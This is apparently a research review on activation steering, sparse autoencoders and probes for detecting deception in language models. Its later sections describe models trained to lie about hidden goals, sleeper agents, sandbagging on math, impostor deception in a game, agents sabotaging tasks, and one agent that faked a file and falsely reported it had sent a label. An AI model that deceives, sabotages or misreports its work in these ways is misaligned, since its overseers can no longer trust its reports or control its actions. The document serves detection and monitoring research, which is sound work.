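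Many edges that do almost nothing alone can together produce most of the effect. In Qwen, 16,100 edges account for 85% of the effect, an average of about 0.005% each. This average is rough because some edges matter far more than others and their effects interact, but someone who patched those edges one at a time would probably also call the effect diffuse. A person can describe what each group of heads does in the 26-head circuit for indirect-object identification, but nobody can do that for thousands of edges, even if they make up a small share of the network.

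The random circuits count against part of the 2024 conclusion because they show that the refusal effect runs through particular connections. Golechha and Dao never patched more than two components together, so they could not have detected such a subnetwork. They also inferred that diffuse effects make circuit analysis based on patching "both harder and less helpful". They were right that it is harder, but Cheng and colleagues got useful results from such an analysis.

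Refusal may be an unusually easy case, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their findings may not extend to other concepts. Even for refusal, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that the post-training method affects both the direction and how concentrated the underlying computation is. The layer where a vector is added also matters. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that one vector trained to improve mathematical reasoning, added at the second-to-last layer, acted directly on the word scores and through the MLP, largely bypassing attention. A vector added in the middle of a network can act through many more components, so there is probably no general answer to whether steering is sparse.

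### How long steering has to last

Golechha and Dao claimed that a model needs steering throughout its answer. Two newer papers cast doubt on this as a general rule. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), a random draw at each token decided whether to add the steering vector. In two model families, steering only a fraction of the tokens recovered most of the full effect on toxicity and emotional tone, with less damage to fluency. The best strength rose as the fraction fell, so steering fewer tokens may partly amount to applying the same total steering in larger amounts per token.

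*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which the model was steered only at the beginning. Brief steering, often at a single token, kept much of the effect of steering throughout. This is close to the explanation Golechha and Dao rejected, that a push at the start is enough and the model then continues consistently.

*One Token Can Be Enough* leaves open whether steering creates a lasting internal state or whether the words already generated sustain the effect. One could test this by steering the first token, deleting all stored activations, and having the unsteered model reread the text and continue. If the behavior persists, the words are enough to sustain it. The 2024 comparison of token probabilities resembles this test, and the large differences it found at some positions suggest that in Mistral the words alone were not always enough.

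### Steering and natural activations

Golechha and Dao judged their dishonesty vector by how well it steered the output. *Causal Abstraction* contains a general objection to this test, which is that steering can push activations to values no input would produce. In the extreme case, activations could have the same value along a direction for every input. The model could not then be using that direction to distinguish between inputs, but a large enough push along it might still change the output.

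Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, investigated how far this applies in practice. They began with a case in which an edit does change what the model computes from. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, then changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. If the model uses that representation, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had not merely made a particular answer more likely.

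Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, a common kind of steering vector, on ordinary language tasks. They gave Llama ten English-Spanish word pairs with the translations shuffled, followed by a word to translate. The function vector is the average output of selected attention heads on correctly paired examples, and adding it can make the model translate correctly despite the shuffled pairs. Qwen's task was to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense. As a reference, they copied the activations from a correct prompt into the steering layer and every later layer, always at the last token.

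The function vectors achieved 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between activations on the shuffled and correct prompts. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to that natural length, the effect fell below 2%. Copying the natural activation at only the steering layer also had almost no effect. The function vectors therefore worked without recreating the activation that the model normally has at that point when it performs the task. In Qwen, several vectors of the same length in other structured directions worked at least as well as the correct one.

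These results cover one task and one layer per model, and Shih and colleagues intervened only at the last token of the prompt. If the model stores the task across several positions or layers, as it may, copying one activation should fail. They also chose settings where steering worked well, and steering with a smaller vector at every token, as in the dishonesty experiments, may behave differently. Even so, the 20 successes in Mistral show only that the vector is an effective way to control the model. A stronger test would compare the vector's length with the size of the difference between naturally honest and dishonest activations, and check whether a vector of that size still works.

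Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, raise a related problem. For weak steering, adding αv changes the logits by about αJv, where the matrix J describes how the logits respond to small changes in the activation. If another vector n has no effect on them, so that Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv,

and v + n steers as well as v. Success at steering cannot show which of the two the model uses. This is correct for a given input, but J differs between inputs, and a vector that does nothing for any of them may be rare.

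Their experiments are harder to interpret. They compared vectors from mean differences with vectors from principal component analysis for five traits, including truthfulness, and found similar effects even where the vectors had little in common. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54. A vector that makes text more positive should make it more negative when reversed, so nearly equal effects may mean that neither vector changed the text much. The shared refusal circuits that Cheng and colleagues found are better evidence that very different vectors can have the same effect.

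### How directions form during training

Research on how representations emerge is still limited, and the main studies don't follow a dishonesty direction like the one in Mistral. The closest, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), examines why models come to separate true from false statements. They hypothesize that false statements tend to occur together, so a model that detects one can better predict the next. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as expected by chance.

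To test the idea, they trained small transformers on pairs of facts, such as a country's capital followed by a person's nationality. With probability ρ both facts were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that works out from the first fact which case it is in can reduce its average error on the second by up to

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. If half of the pairs are false, this is 1 bit. In most of their experiments 99% were true, which leaves a saving of only about 0.08 bits. A direction for truth formed anyway, in two stages. The models memorized the facts quickly, and only much later did true and false statements become linearly separable.

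In the simplest version, Ravfogel and colleagues could also explain the mechanism. The model compares the attribute it predicts with the one in the text. If they match, the two contributions partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. The normalization step divides by the vector's length, so a shorter vector produces more extreme logits and a more confident prediction of the next fact. This is the kind of account Golechha and Dao asked for. However, "true" here means only that an attribute usually follows a subject in the training data, and recognizing a false statement is different from producing one dishonestly.

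Two studies of larger models got different results on when steering starts to work during training. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, extracted their directions in nearly the same way as the 2024 paper. In the model CrystalCoder, steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could express anger earlier when prompted. Sadness became steerable even later. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found working directions within the first 0.22% of the training of OLMo-3-7B. The timing varied among the four traits they studied, which included "evil" and sycophancy. Humor had barely become steerable by the end of training.

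The difference may come partly from the methods. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled each vector to the size of the activations in the model they were steering, because this size changes a great deal during training. She and colleagues used one fixed scaling factor throughout, which may have suited some stages of training and not others. The two groups also studied different concepts in different models.

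Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the early directions still steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. They conclude that later training adjusts how strongly a model expresses a trait but does not build the direction from scratch. This mostly held for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that "evil" vectors extracted during most of its training had almost no effect on the chat version.

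## Sparse autoencoders and deception probes after the paper

Golechha and Dao mentioned sparse autoencoders briefly in 2024 but did not test them. In two later papers and a blog post, Golechha and co-authors tested popular ways of finding representations and reported serious problems. Other researchers have since built much larger tests of deception probes.

### Feature absorption

A latent is a direction that a sparse autoencoder learns, together with its coefficient. It "fires" when its coefficient is above zero, and researchers usually name it after the texts on which it fires most strongly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that these names can mislead. Golechha was one of the paper's six authors, and it appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

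In "A is for Absorption" (2024), Chanin et al. tested sparse autoencoders on the first letter of a word, a concept with a known right answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, examples like "tartan has the first letter: T" and let it complete the pattern for a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the word, then looked for the most similar latent in each of the sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for the model. No sparse autoencoder identified first letters as well as the probes did.

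One latent in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often its detections are right with how many S-words it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't fire on "short", because another latent, which responds to variants of that word, had absorbed the general feature. This second latent's cosine similarity with the probe's S direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of "S". Setting it to zero hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other latent did, and this effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the S component from its direction.

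The training penalty explains why this happens. Suppose that a general feature f₁ and a specific feature f₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, and that f₂ never occurs without f₁. With one latent for each, an input that contains both costs two units of penalty. If the second latent's direction becomes f₁ + f₂, it can reproduce the same activation alone, for one unit. With δ for the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the average penalty is

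p(both) × (2 − δ) + p(f₁ only),

which falls as δ rises. In their toy example f₁ occurs in 25% of inputs and f₂ in 5%, so full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof ignores the fact that f₁ + f₂ is longer than either feature. If all directions must have length 1, the coefficient has to be √2 and the penalty is about 0.27, which is still cheaper than keeping the features apart.

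To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues divided the number of clear cases by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They counted a case only if none of the main latents for the letter activated and one other latent had a dominant effect on the answer. These criteria probably make the rates too low, because they exclude cases where the main latent activates weakly or the effect is spread over several latents. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. The rate was higher in larger and sparser autoencoders and varied widely between letters.

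The first-letter task is token-aligned, so this evidence comes from the kind of convenient case Golechha and Dao complained about. The argument about the penalty applies more generally, wherever a broad feature has specific cases, as dishonesty probably does. A latent for dishonesty might fire on invented excuses but not on false denials of theft, if a latent for such denials had absorbed it. Chanin and colleagues didn't test this, though they name deceptive behavior as a case where such gaps would matter.

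### Patterns that also appear in random data

The blog post concerns how concepts are arranged relative to one another. Park and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that Gemma and Llama 3 represent categories in a regular geometric form. For example, kinds of animals lie at the corners of a polytope, the many-dimensional equivalent of a triangle or pyramid, and the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the direction for "animal". They tested this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts words into hierarchies. The work won first prize at the ICML workshop that had accepted Golechha and Dao's paper.

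In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post for the 2025 ICLR conference, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on nonsense categories of around a hundred unrelated objects each. The polytopes and right angles appeared again. They also appeared for the animal categories when the model's unembedding matrix contained random numbers instead of trained values, so they can't come from training.

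Part of the explanation is that Park and colleagues first "whiten" the word vectors, rescaling them to spread equally in all directions, which pushes them toward being perpendicular. Even without whitening, random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In n dimensions, their cosine similarity averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Polytopes arise just as easily, because in thousands of dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the shape spanned by a few others.

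*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* includes a small example with an invented category, the "blegg". Let three tokens have perpendicular vectors a, b and c of length 1, call all three bleggs, and represent the category by their average, m = (a + b + c)/3. Then

m · (a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

so the step from the category to one of its members is perpendicular to the category, just as for animals and mammals. (The post uses the sum of the three vectors, for which this equation fails, but the argument works with the average.)

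Golechha and colleagues also found that the directions for joy and sadness were perpendicular, although they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. This is weaker evidence than the results with nonsense categories and random matrices, since words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences. The nonsense and random results show that these measurements would look much the same if models had no learned geometry of concepts, but they don't show that models lack one.

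The post also notes that the method covers only concepts that a pair of single tokens, such as "king" and "queen", can express, and that it is unclear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy this way. Studying representations therefore doesn't automatically avoid the single-token problem Golechha and Dao described.

### A game that rewards deception

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied deception over whole games instead of single answers. Seven language models play a game in which five crewmates complete tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them without getting caught. In meetings, the players discuss for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. Each model receives the rules and its role but no examples of deception, so the impostors have to invent their own alibis. The paper defines a lie as an intentionally false statement. Deception also includes true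 statements and actions meant to mislead, such as changing the subject.

They ran 400 games with Llama 3.3 70B and Microsoft's Phi-4 and had GPT-4o-mini rate each step for lying and deception. Then they trained probes on a middle layer of Phi-4, using data from outside the game, and applied them to the game. They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive step scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A probe trained on the honesty data of Zou and colleagues reached 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

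These numbers are hard to interpret because the deception label nearly coincides with the impostor role, and the prompt states the role. A probe that detected the phrase "You are an Impostor" would also score well. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this possibility. Comparing an impostor's lies with the same impostor's true statements would be a better test.

They tested sparse-autoencoder features on Llama 3.3, again to separate impostors from crewmates. The best of the ten features they list was "The assistant should promote and embody honesty", with an AUROC of 0.967, followed by "Acts of deception and dishonesty" with 0.851. Four features scored exactly 0.500, the score a feature would get if it never fired. The feature for contexts involving deception or lying scored 0.182, far worse than chance, although someone choosing by name might well have picked it. When they steered the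 impostors with the top features, weak steering changed nothing and stronger steering made the model hallucinate.

The probes and the features came from different models, so this is only a loose comparison of the two methods, and the difference between 0.99 and 0.967 doesn't show which is better. But a probe is simpler, and the researcher doesn't have to guess which of thousands of named features will work.

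The best defense of sparse autoencoders is that they are meant for finding out which features exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues, calls linear probes the more direct tool for a concept that the researcher has already chosen. But a probe needs labeled examples, so it can't reveal a behavior that nobody has thought to label. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for latents that fire more after fine-tuning, then intervened on those latents to find the ones responsible for misaligned behavior.

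Sparse autoencoders also have problems as tools for discovery. Barez and colleagues report that retraining a sparse autoencoder with a different random seed often preserves fewer than half of its features. They also describe a method in which a language model compares many answers from two models and summarizes the differences. This method matched one based on sparse autoencoders on many dimensions without using either model's internals.

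### Probes on working agents

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. They built about three quarters of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply to an existing conversation. To score a new transcript, they append such a question and subtract the probe's score for one reply from its score for the other. They can therefore probe for an open-ended behavior at a fixed place in the transcript, much as in a token-aligned task. The question comes after the behavior, so it doesn't change what the agent did.

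They tested the probes on agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. The best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two collections of such tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

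The monitors were at a disadvantage because they had no access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt, both of which may have influenced the activations that the probes read. A probe that detected only the instruction to sabotage, and not the sabotage itself, would have raised many false alarms, because Hollinsworth and colleagues counted the steps before the sabotage began as negatives.

In a harder test, they used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial can be a lie from one version and true from another, so the text alone isn't enough to identify a lie. Seven of the versions came from *Did you lie*, where probes had done poorly. The new probes reached 90.4% to 99.7% on five of the eight, but only 63% on a model that hid its mathematical ability. A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and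 denying a lie, did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

The collection covers only falsehoods, so it leaves out much deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which moves Among Us into Minecraft, cites earlier work finding that impostors rely more on equivocation than on outright lies.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, studied agents that had not been told to deceive. The agents worked through everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressure, such as a broken file or an order from an authority. One agent could not read a return label it was supposed to forward. It wrote its own text file under the same name, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. Across nine models, the share of misleading reports ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues judged whether a report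 was misleading, not whether the agent meant to deceive, so some of these reports may be mistakes.

They trained separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation, and tested them on real Gemini transcripts:

| Target | Deceptive / other transcripts | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
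| All three types | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

An AUROC of 0.979 is high, but it averages over all thresholds, and a monitor has to use one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the falsification probe caught 7 of 37 transcripts, and at 2% it caught 21. The false-alarm rate is per turn, so a service with 100,000 honest turns a day would get about 2,000 false alarms a day at the 2% rate. The detection rates are also uncertain because they are based on only 37 positive transcripts.

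Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than Gemini's. The result shows that GLM's activations carry information about whether a report matches the record. This may be useful for monitoring closed models, but it is not evidence of how Gemini represents its own false reports.

### Detection and explanation

Deception over long interactions now gets a good deal of attention, so the charge that it is neglected is much weaker than it was in 2024. Golechha and Dao also wanted to know how a representation arises and how it changes the model's answer, but a probe's accuracy doesn't measure either.

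Barez and colleagues illustrate the difference with a probe for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger such as the year 2024 appears. The probe's direction came from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?", and it detected the misbehavior with an AUROC above 99%. One explanation is that the trigger moves the activations so far that many directions would separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. If so, the probe is a good detector, but its success is little evidence of what the direction means or whether the model uses it.

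More powerful probes make this problem worse. One of the probes in *Telling FIBS* is a small transformer with about 7 million parameters, and it might combine pieces of information that the model never combines. Simple linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of it on most of the larger models, which is somewhat reassuring, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 and the transformer probe scored 0.98.

Barez and colleagues suggest asking whether removing a sparse-autoencoder feature removes the behavior, whether activating it alone produces the behavior, and whether it affects anything else. The honesty feature in Among Us detected impostors well but failed to steer them. Golechha and Dao never tried removing their Mistral vector. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation.

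A monitor can be useful without an explanation of how the model works, but its failures are then hard to diagnose. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials in enterprise conversations. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, where the model behaved normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal there, and they give a similar explanation for the 63% result on the model that hid its mathematical ability. They support the second explanation with further experiments, including one in which the AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior. But without knowing how the model stores and uses the goal, it is difficult to tell whether the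 model lacked the belief or the probe failed to detect it.
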